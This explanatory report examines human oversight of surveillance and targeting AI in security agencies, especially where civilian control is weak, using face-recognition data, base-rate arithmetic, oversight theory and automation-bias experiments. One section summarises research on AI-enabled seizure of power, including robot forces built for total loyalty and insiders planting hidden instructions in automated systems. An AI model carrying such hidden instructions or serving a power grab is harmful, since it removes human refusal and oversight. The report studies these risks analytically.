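# Human oversight of security-agency AI where civilian control is weak

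## Security agencies, their AI systems and what oversight means

Police forces, intelligence services and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more faces, messages, records and buildings than their staff could examine by hand. The software usually flags a person or an object, and somebody in the agency decides whether to watch, stop, detain or attack. Most agencies say that a human makes that last decision. Whether this protects anyone depends partly on the officer who decides and partly on whether anybody outside the agency can look at the results and object.

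In this report, a security agency means a police force, a domestic or foreign intelligence service, or a military intelligence or targeting unit. Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks, scores or flags people from cameras, phones, records or online activity. Targeting AI proposes people, buildings or objects for attack.

### What the agencies use AI for

Face matching is the most familiar use and by far the best documented. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, facial recognition software estimates how similar two faces are, and police use it to check an image against a list of known people. After a crime, an investigator can run a still photograph through a database. Live facial recognition compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. On 18 March 2026, London officers scanned an estimated 31,360 faces in just over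 five hours on the High Road in Wood Green, against a watchlist of 17,338, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

Other systems work by combining records. Software that links individually unremarkable records, such as visa files and social media posts, can identify people whom no official had thought to look for. The US government reportedly did this in early 2025 under the name "Catch and Revoke". It used AI to review foreign students' accounts, with the reported aim of cancelling the visas of those whom officials took for Hamas supporters, according to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study by the UK campaign group Privacy International. Agencies can also buy a good deal of personal data instead of collecting it themselves, and Just Security, a US forum on law and security, has warned about what language models could extract from it.

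Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also suited to analysing intercepted conversations, which intelligence services gather in far greater numbers than analysts can read. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance and cyber unit, has been building one using millions of Arabic conversations intercepted from Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian. The Guardian's account, published in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, reports that the model is meant to analyse intercepts and cites experts' warnings that such models make mistakes and can deepen biases. An officer who reads only a summary may have no quick way to tell whether the model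 has mistaken a joke for a threat.

Armed forces also use AI to help choose what to attack. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform for command and intelligence, runs on software from the company Palantir. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began in February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. Those totals indicate the pace of the strikes, but not how many targets the software proposed and how many planners had picked beforehand. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a Washington hearing that September at which critics raised concerns about the pace of AI targeting.

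### From data to action: the path of one flag

The Wood Green deployment is useful because the Metropolitan Police (the Met) published what became of its alerts. The process behind an alert begins well before anyone walks past the camera, when officers draw up the watchlist and choose its photographs. Errors at this stage lead to wrongful alerts, because the system will accurately match a person who should not be on the list.

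The camera then captures a face, and the software scores each comparison for similarity. Somebody has to choose the score above which the system alerts an officer, and the Met set this threshold at 0.64. When a score falls below it, the system does nothing, and no officer learns how close the score came. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore made a decision about all 31,360 passers-by before the officer on the pavement makes any.

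Operator review comes next. The officer who sees the flag checks it before anyone acts on it. In Wood Green there were 22 alerts. The police confirmed 19 as correct and two as false, and listed one as true but unconfirmed. They made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on eleven alerts. A correct match is not in itself a reason to arrest. Even if the three alerts not confirmed as correct are all among those eleven, officers took no action on at least eight confirmed matches.

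McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested the wrong people after treating candidate matches from facial recognition as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The matches were only leads to investigate. British inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

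The last step is the affected person's chance to contest the flag. The South East Londoner reported that officers stopped a man named Thompson after a false match. They held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He then brought a legal challenge, which he could do because the officers had stopped him in person and told him about a watchlist. Someone whose phone an intelligence service begins to monitor after a flag will probably never find out, and a person on a target list may get no notice before a strike.

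A face match is either right or wrong, and a passport or fingerprint can settle it on the spot. Software that scores people for loyalty or dangerousness makes judgments that no document can settle, such as whether a student supports Hamas. The reviewing officer has nothing comparably firm to check the score against, and the person has nothing comparably firm to offer in reply.

### False positives and base rates

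A false positive is a flag on someone outside the group the agency is looking for. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the group whom the system flags. The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the group. These two rates largely determine how likely a flagged person is to belong to the group, and public claims about accuracy tend to leave out the base rate.

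The share of flags that are right is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of wanted people whom the system catches and *f* the false positive rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives real values for *t* and *f* from a test of a commercial system for UK police. The laboratory used video of some 4,000 walks that 401 volunteers had made past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The table applies the laboratory's rates for a watchlist of 18,000 to two imagined crowds of 30,000 people, one with 20 people on the list and the other with two.

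| Threshold | Listed people flagged | False alerts in the crowd | Alerts that are right, if 20 are listed | Alerts that are right, if 2 are listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 36 | 34% | 5% |
| 55 | 89% | 5 | 77% | 25% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 or 2 | 92% | 54% |

The last two columns show the same software used on different crowds. At a threshold of 55, a flag is probably right in the first of these columns and probably wrong in the second. Raising the threshold helps a good deal, but the software then misses more of the people on the list. The laboratory also expects a list a tenth as long to produce about a tenth of the false alerts.

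These rates are less certain than they look. At threshold 55 the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, involving three volunteers. It used a watchlist of 180,000 and divided the rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000. At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the rate for Black women was about five times the average for all volunteers. With a list of 18,000, the rate for Black women exceeded the maximum of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable at that setting. It did not test how many of the errors an operator would have caught.

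A facial recognition system can have a very low false positive rate even when all its alerts are wrong. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The Met also reports its false alerts as a share of faces seen. By that measure, the two in Wood Green come to 0.006%, but they were 9% of the people flagged.

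Street policing is a comparatively easy case, since a busy London high road seems to hold a fair number of wanted people. Suppose instead that an intelligence service screens ten million people for ten who are planning an attack, using software that catches all ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 10,010 people, of whom only ten are planning an attack. An officer who rejected every flag would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all ten attackers, while one who accepted every flag would treat about 10,000 innocent people as suspects.

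### Who does the checking

The officer who reviews a flag works for the agency, and so does everyone who supervises that officer, including the commander who approves the deployment, the legal adviser and the internal auditor. Internal supervision can catch problems. For example, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias, before the ICO audited it as the data protection regulator. But a police chief can also set aside an awkward internal report.

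Institutional oversight starts outside the chain of command, with a court, a parliament, an inspector or an auditor. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on running their security forces, groups parliamentary committees and ombudsman offices with internal audit units. Internal audit units are better kept separate, because their auditors answer to the people whose work they review. In Britain, the Information Commissioner, the police inspectorate, the police complaints body, the equality commission and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner all help oversee police face recognition. A government consultation called this arrangement inefficient, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner had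 just been filled, after its biometrics half had been vacant for almost a year and its camera half since the previous August.

Journalists, lawyers, campaigners and ordinary citizens provide public oversight. They can publish and sue, but they cannot order an agency to open its files, so much of their effect comes from pressing institutions that can. Thompson's complaint reached a newspaper through a campaign group, and he sued to try to get a court involved. Where no domestic court or parliament is willing to act, pressure has to come from abroad, through measures such as regional court rulings, suppliers' refusals to sell, export controls, sanctions and conditions on aid. In *We need to stop the spies abusing Silicon Valley's runaway AI*, Duncan argues for a ban on exporting AI for national security work to countries without basic safeguards.

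### Weak civilian control, and how to recognise it

Civilian control of a security agency is weak to the extent that no independent civilian body can inspect, correct or punish the agency. A low-accountability state is one where this weakness is normal. DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization* lists what overseers of intelligence services need: access to staff, sites and secret files; independence from politicians and from the service; the discretion to keep secrets; and authority, including the power to compel testimony under oath. Most outward signs of weak control result from a lack of access, independence or authority.

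The easiest sign of weak civilian control to check is the lack of a published law setting out what the agency may do. Without one, inspectors have no standard to apply and citizens have no law to cite. Another sign is a service head who answers only to the president, since the one person able to discipline the service is then often the one who gains most from its work. An inspector who holds the post but has no access to the files is harder to spot from outside, because the annual reports keep appearing. DCAF warns that secrecy can leave oversight "almost entirely dependent on the good will" of the services. In the courts, the sign is that judges accept the agency's word that national security is at stake without ever examining the secret material themselves.

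Reprisals against people who complain may be the most telling sign of weak oversight, and are certainly the hardest to count. When reprisals succeed, nobody complains, so the service's record looks the same as that of a well-behaved one.

Elected governments also show some of these signs. British police have used live facial recognition for years without a comprehensive statute, and the Home Office published its response to a consultation on one only in November 2026. Privacy International found that the UK exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. Just Security notes that the US Congress has allowed the National Security Agency to decline to say how much of Americans' communications it collects under a warrantless foreign surveillance programme, so even a very large increase might never become public. The EU's AI Act exempts national security. Duncan thinks countries "across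 the democracy spectrum" leave too much to the executive.

States differ in this. The Met publishes every deployment, including the ones that embarrass it. Thompson could go to court, and the inspectorate could criticise the police in public without losing its budget the next year. In a low-accountability state, the signs of low accountability occur together and reinforce one another. The lack of a statute weakens lawsuits, deferential courts protect officials who punish complainants, and inspectors learn not to ask questions.

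### Why the evidence is scarce

Security agencies work in secret, and their software is often opaque even to the people who run it. Duncan calls this the "double black box", a phrase from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks. Privacy International says it had to piece its account together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and official statements. Part of the Unit 8200 story came from a public lecture by a former military technologist who said he had overseen the project.

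Security agencies may not disclose how they used AI even after a strike kills many people. In the Iran war a US airstrike hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so outsiders had little way to confirm this.

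The public evidence is also uneven. Most of the firm numbers above come from London because the police there release them. A force that answers to nobody has little reason to record such figures, let alone publish them. Auditors write about the agencies that let them in. Leaked files can describe one unit in one year in great detail without showing whether it was typical. A court ruling establishes what an agency had to do, but the agency may not have complied. Experiments on reviewers can isolate cause and effect, but usually with volunteers who have no commander waiting for an answer. Combining these sources country by country would make the well-documented places look worst and the closed ones look uneventful. It is safer to assess each kind of evidence separately and ask what it could have detected in a state that was trying to hide its conduct.

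## Theory: what makes a human check effective, and why it fails without accountability

Theory can specify what must be true of a secret service officer, and of the officer's superiors, before the officer's rejection of an AI system's flag could protect anyone, though it cannot show how often officers reject flags. Computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers have asked what a person needs in order to supervise a machine. Political scientists have asked for much longer how governments, including dictatorships, control the armed people who work for them. Operator review in a state with weak civilian control raises both questions.

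### What the reviewing officer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of a human check to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. The person must have the power to intervene, meaning that some available action would avert the harm. They must have access to enough information to see the risk and know which action would stop it. They must have the self-control to settle on that action and carry it through, which an exhausted or drunk supervisor may lack. They must also have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

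Philosophers hold someone morally responsible only if that person has, roughly, power, information and self-control. An officer who lacks any of these is therefore a poor safeguard, and also a poor target for blame when a flag is wrong. People seem to sense this about themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

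In a hypothetical intelligence service that answers only to the president, software has flagged a shopkeeper because of a pattern in his phone calls. An officer's screen shows two buttons, one to approve the flag and one to reject it.

Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to make a difference but do not, such as a broken stop button or a supervisor's actions that everyone in the workplace ignores. The officer's reject button is a pseudo-option if a commander quietly restores rejected flags, or if another unit detains the shopkeeper anyway. A visitor looking at the screen could not tell. The evidence would be in the records of what later happened to the people whom officers had cleared, and the service holds those records.

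Information is harder to get. To judge the flag, the officer needs to know how often the software is wrong and what else might explain the calls. Secret services deliberately divide knowledge among units, so she may see a score without the recordings behind it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that vendors may overstate how reliable their products are, and that local officials adjust their data to please the centre. Measuring the error rate also requires someone to find out which flags were wrong. A service that detains people without trial or forces them to confess will record many of its mistakes as successes, so nobody there would know the true error rate.

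Checking a machine all day weakens a person's self-control. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. An officer checking a queue of names on a night shift is under more pressure than these volunteers, because a supervisor wants the queue empty.

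An officer who expects to lose her job for rejecting a flag can still reject it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, so on their definitions fear leaves her power intact. Fear changes her intentions instead, and fitting intentions are probably the condition that an unaccountable service is least likely to meet. Her role already gives her conflicting aims, because she is supposed to guard against wrongful flags while her superiors judge her on catching enemies. Having to answer for decisions can help, since people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention. But if only a rejection requires a written report, people may stop rejecting flags. The officer in the example answers to superiors who will ask about an enemy she missed but never about the shopkeeper.

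### How the rule itself can do harm

An agency can satisfy a legal requirement for human review without meeting any of these conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the requirement itself then causes harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for such oversight. None of those that require "meaningful" oversight defines it, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably do what the documents require.

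Green's larger claim is that when a rule promises that a human will decide, legislators and the public worry less about whether the software is any good, and agencies can adopt tools that they could not otherwise defend. If a tool then harms someone, its suppliers and the agency's leaders can blame the operator. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had put the system's error rate at 96%. The detective had used the tool badly, but the chief and the suppliers had provided it.

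Judges can be falsely reassured in the same way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the judge kept discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because it found he would have received it without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score unless it affects sentences, in which case it needs testing, and a judge's discretion can't replace that testing.

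Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and would forbid them to use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green's account of the problem fits the president's intelligence service better than this remedy does. The cases come mostly from courts, police forces and welfare offices in countries where somebody can publish a police chief's error rate. The intelligence service has nobody independent to submit a justification to, and it can still announce that a human makes every decision.

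Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures without real enforcement. They compared six systems in countries from the United States to China and found the same features enabling repression in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences. One of these features was users ignoring the rules, which cancelled out the human check. They chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, so the study leaves out whatever the most secretive services use.

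### An illustration: ten million people and one reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a service screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real suspects. Its software catches 90% of the suspects and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That produces 900 true flags and 99,990 false ones, so under 1% of the flags are right.

Anastasopoulos and Lian, who use the same base rate of one threat per 10,000 citizens, conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is slightly overstated, because a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make nine flags in ten correct, and face matching at its stricter settings comes within a factor of ten of that rate. As they say themselves, their pessimism is much better justified for software that tries to predict who will cause trouble among people about whom the state knows nothing in particular.

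Someone now has to check 100,890 flags. At 20 seconds each, about as long as some Israeli officers have said they spent approving a human target, the work takes about 560 hours, or 14 weeks for one officer. At 30 minutes each, it takes about 50,400 hours, or a year's work for about 28 officers. An agency that bought the software to save labour will be tempted to choose the shorter check.

Even if a competent half-hour review clears 95% of the innocent people and mistakenly clears only 10% of the suspects, it leaves 810 suspects and about 5,000 innocent people on the list. Each remaining name then has about a 14% chance of belonging to a suspect.

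How any one officer decides is a further matter. Let *q* be the chance, as she believes, that the flag in front of her is right. Let *F* be what it costs her personally to harm an innocent person, and *M* what it costs her personally to clear a real suspect. Either cost can include punishment, a lost promotion or a bad conscience. If she approves the flag, the person is innocent with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected cost is (1 − *q*)*F*. If she clears it, her expected cost is *qM*. She therefore clears the flag only if

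(1 − *q*)*F* > *qM*

| Her belief that the flag is right (*q*) | She clears it only if *F* is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | about one hundredth of *M* |
| 50% | *M* |
| 90% | nine times *M* |

An officer who knows the true figure will start clearing flags if she has even a slight reason to care about innocent people. If *F* is zero, she clears none, as long as she thinks a flag might be right and missing a suspect would be at all bad for her.

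Every failure of review looks the same in the service's records, where it appears as an approval. The model helps distinguish the causes. Sometimes reviewers overestimate how accurate the system is. Green cites research in which London police believed live facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. An officer who thinks 90% of flags are correct, when only 0.9% are, will approve nearly all of them even if she cares a lot about not harming innocent people. Telling her the base rate could be enough to change her decisions.

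If *F* were zero, she might know that 99 of every 100 names are wrong and still approve the whole list, because nobody would ever ask her about them. *M* is seldom zero, since a missed attacker tends to become known, sometimes very publicly, and somebody will look up who cleared him. This imbalance exists in democracies too, and training and better screens do not correct it. The officer needs either a conscience she can safely act on or somebody who will hold her to account for the innocent people on the lists she approves.

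An officer with accurate beliefs and good incentives can still fail for lack of time. In 20 seconds she learns nothing that distinguishes one flag from another, so *q* is the same for all of them, and her only consistent choices are to approve everything or clear everything. If she cares about innocent people, she will clear everything, including the 900 suspects, and her commander will probably replace her. With half an hour per flag, she might find evidence that raises *q* for some names and lowers it for others, which is the purpose of having a reviewer.

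The model is crude in several ways. One that matters a great deal here is that it counts anyone the service is looking for as a real suspect. If the service is looking for peaceful critics of the president, a well-informed and unhurried reviewer makes the repression more accurate.

### Patrols and alarms

If conscience does not supply *F*, somebody with power over the officer has to find out about the innocent person and care. Economists and political scientists study this as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, as a car owner does to a mechanic, but the agent knows more about the job, may have other aims, and cannot be fully observed. In a democracy, the chain of delegation runs from voters to parliament, then to the agency and the officer. In a low-accountability state, it begins with the ruler, and the people whom the software flags are not principals at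 any point in it.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether legislators keep control when they delegate to expert officials. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects these officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating means giving up control, and another that trusts oversight to prevent this.

The best-known account of how that oversight works is McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which defended the US Congress against the charge that it neglected the agencies it was meant to supervise. The paper argued that critics were looking only for "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to find problems. Congress relied more on "fire alarms", procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and go to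 court. It stepped in when somebody complained. This suits busy legislators because they spend no time on agencies that are behaving well.

An alarm sounds only if the injured person knows about the injury, dares to report it and can reach somebody able to act. An American trade association in dispute with a regulator can usually do all three, but a person flagged by an intelligence service can often do none of them. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, officers approve every flag, one in a hundred of the 99,990 innocent people flagged finds out, and one in twenty of those dares to complain. There will be about 50 complaints, or one for every 2,000 mistakes. A ruler who judged the software by the number of complaints would greatly overestimate its accuracy. The problem is worse with targeting AI, because the person with the strongest grounds for complaint may be dead.

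Patrols do not depend on victims coming forward. An inspector who drew 200 approved flags at random and spent half an hour on each would need 100 hours, and would expect to find about two that were right. An inspection this small could expose the whole programme, so expense cannot explain why a state does without one. The inspector also needs access to the files and enough protection to report what is in them. Covert surveillance needs patrols more than ordinary policing does because its victims are unaware of it, but a service that can hide surveillance from its victims can usually keep inspectors out too.

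Inspectors are agents too, and a frightened or corrupt one is of little use. Somebody has to want an honest report, and in a state without an independent parliament or courts, the ruler is the only one left who might.

### What the ruler wants from a check

A ruler who does not face real elections has an unusually dangerous principal-agent problem, because the agents are armed. Forces strong enough to protect a government are also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually infer from it that rulers who face grave threats run the greatest risk of a coup, because they have to build strong armies.

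McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute that inference with a simple model. A ruler appoints a general and gives him resources. A loyal general must then defeat an outside threat, which he does with probability *p*, and if he wins he keeps *b*, his share of the benefits under the existing ruler. A general who attempts a coup succeeds with probability *w* and pays a cost *c*. He must still defeat the threat before he can enjoy the full benefit of ruling, which the model sets at 1. Loyalty is worth *pb* to him and a coup is worth *pw* − *c*, so he rebels only if

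*p*(*w* − *b*) > *c*

A larger threat lowers *p*, which makes the left side smaller and the general more loyal, because he gains little by seizing a state that is likely to fall to someone else. With illustrative values of *w* = 0.67, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, a general with an 80% chance of beating the threat rebels, since 0.8 × 0.37 is about 0.3, which is more than *c*. With a 40% chance he stays loyal, since 0.4 × 0.37 is about 0.15, which is less than *c*.

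On this account, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the general loyal with some mix of rewards and constraints, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The dilemma arises when the armed forces know more about the threat than the ruler does. The ruler may then give them too little to meet a serious threat, or so much that a coup becomes attractive when the threat turns out to be small.

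Surveillance AI bears directly on that gap in knowledge, though McMahon and Slantchev do not discuss it. The service that runs the screening software also tells the ruler how serious the threat is, and the ruler may mistake 100,890 flags for 100,890 enemies. A service that wants a bigger budget has little reason to correct that mistake. An independent check on the flags would give the ruler a second estimate, so by this logic a prudent ruler should want such a check. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe what they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". False positives overwhelm the security services and give loyal citizens a grievance, while a stricter threshold misses real opponents. An autocrat who must live with such errors would benefit from knowing how many there are, which is another reason to want an independent check.

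In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens argues that autocrats cannot fully protect themselves from both their own colleagues and the public. To prevent a coup, a ruler does best to split the security apparatus into several organisations and recruit from a narrow, trusted section of society. Managing popular unrest requires a single organisation that recruits from across society, because it has better sources among ordinary people. New dictators must therefore choose based on which threat they think is worse, and that choice affects how much violence citizens later suffer. Greitens develops the argument through the histories of Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea.

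The argument seems to extend to operator review. In a service built to prevent coups, rival units keep from each other the records that might clear the shopkeeper. An officer from the president's home region may know nothing about the shopkeeper's neighbourhood and may not much care what happens to him. In the reviewer model, her *q* is badly informed and her *F* is low, although nobody designed the service with flags in mind. A service built to manage unrest would probably review flags better, because its job is to know who the real opponents are.

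Paine (2022) points out that soldiers can defect by failing to put down an uprising as well as by staging a coup, and that competent forces have less motive to save a ruler because they often survive a change of regime intact. A ruler who fears this may not want officers who are used to weighing evidence and declining to act.

A ruler may well want a private report of where the security service has misidentified enemies, but has no use for a reviewer who can obstruct an order. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, Chinese local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. An independent check of the codes' accuracy would have exposed the scheme. It is hard to let inspectors correct a service's mistakes without also letting them notice its abuses, so rulers may prefer to live with the mistakes.

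### If nobody is left to refuse

However weak the reviewing officer's position, she can at least refuse. Human police and soldiers restrain a government in two ways, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also disobey particular orders, as individuals or as a whole organisation. Automation weakens both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the argument to its extreme, a dictator whose army and police consist of drones and robots built to obey with total loyalty and to suppress any uprising. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat the subject at length in *Could a Small Group Use AI to Seize Power?*

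Operator review involves much smaller refusals, such as a junior officer clearing one name. But after a year of reading the files, the 28 officers in the illustration would know that nearly all of the people in them were innocent, and any of the officers might tell a journalist. Software that handled the flags by itself would remove the refusals and most of the witnesses. A state can also keep the officers but lose the check they provide. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a condition in which officials still sign decisions while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible.

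The opposing view is that AI will make autocrats less secure. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states depend on punishment and loyalty, and that neither works on autonomous AI agents. A regime can imprison a disloyal officer, but it cannot put software on trial or frighten it into a confession, and an agent's devotion to the nation or the party would only be simulated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also allows that automated forces could make coups more likely, because insiders might plant hidden instructions in them or hackers might seize them. The ruler comes to depend on whoever builds and maintains the machines. Keeping several rival services to guard against a coup would help little if they all ran on one supplier's software.

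Human checks can also fail for lack of good information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression leaves a dictator less secure because it hides discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this idea with a formal model. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study that applies it to AI. According to the study, frightened citizens leave less useful data behind, and in an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, the AI software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased.

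Much of this argument concerns agents that act on their own. The screening software in the illustration has no loyalties, and a ruler can switch it off. For now, coercion also still needs people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance is not the same as enforcement, and that a regime's enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in Iran, AI cameras installed to catch women who broke the dress code did not stop millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and militias, and although its enforcers could have refused, enough of them obeyed.

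The public is not necessarily safer when its ruler is less secure. A ruler who distrusts the software's assessment of the opposition can, as a precaution, lower the threshold for flagging people, and most of the people harmed are innocent.

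## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

How an officer treats a flag depends partly on how much she trusts the software. Researchers can measure that trust by giving people a task, showing them a machine's advice and recording what they do with it. They look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation despite having evidence that should have led to rejecting it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a recommendation because it comes from a machine, even when the machine is reliable.

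People have died both when operators relied too much on automated systems and when they wrongly overrode them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that failures in the automated tracking and identification equipment of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, and that the habit of defaulting to the automatic settings made matters worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

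### The aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, mostly democracies such as Sweden and Japan, but also Russia and China. Participants used a short guide to aircraft features to decide whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole plane clearly.

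After most answers, a supposed team member offered a recommendation, and the participant could change the answer or keep it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answers after advice from an AI. Participants with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time. The rate rose with background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers measured background with an index of what people had heard about AI, whether they had used it and how they did on a two-question quiz. They attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding of it.

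That would be an uncomfortable result for agencies that give officers an afternoon's training on a new system, but the evidence is weaker than a sample of 9,000 suggests. The peak is close to the average score on the index, so the people most open to the machine's advice were fairly typical respondents. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and the far end of the curve is based on few participants. Switching was also not always a mistake, since the adviser was right in half of the advice conditions. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among these participants' switches that changed the outcome, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about half to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

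Most participants were also bad at the task. On average they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, and guessing would get 2.5. They therefore had little evidence of their own to weigh against the adviser's recommendation, so following it was often reasonable. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right and then heard from an AI.

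People also did not consistently prefer human or AI advisers. They switched their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when it was still in testing, perhaps because they expected a half-trained person to be worse than a half-trained program. The study included Russia and China, which is unusual and welcome, but the researchers sampled only city dwellers there. Their main estimates also pool all nine countries, so we can learn little from them about whether living under an unaccountable security service changes how a person responds to official advice.

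### The same test with West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for real mistakes, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature against the guide.

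| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second row are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI gave no wrong advice. The last row gives a better idea of the danger because it comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted only to the rounds with wrong advice. In those rounds, cadets followed the advice about one time in twelve, and comparable civilians followed it nearly one time in five.

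The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or some 258. If cadets rejected its advice in 229 of those, they turned down almost nine correct recommendations in ten, which is hard to believe of people who identified 77% of the planes correctly in the practice rounds. In most of these rounds, the AI was presumably confirming the cadet's first answer, and the count seems to include such cases even though there was nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. Their finding that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias should therefore carry little weight.

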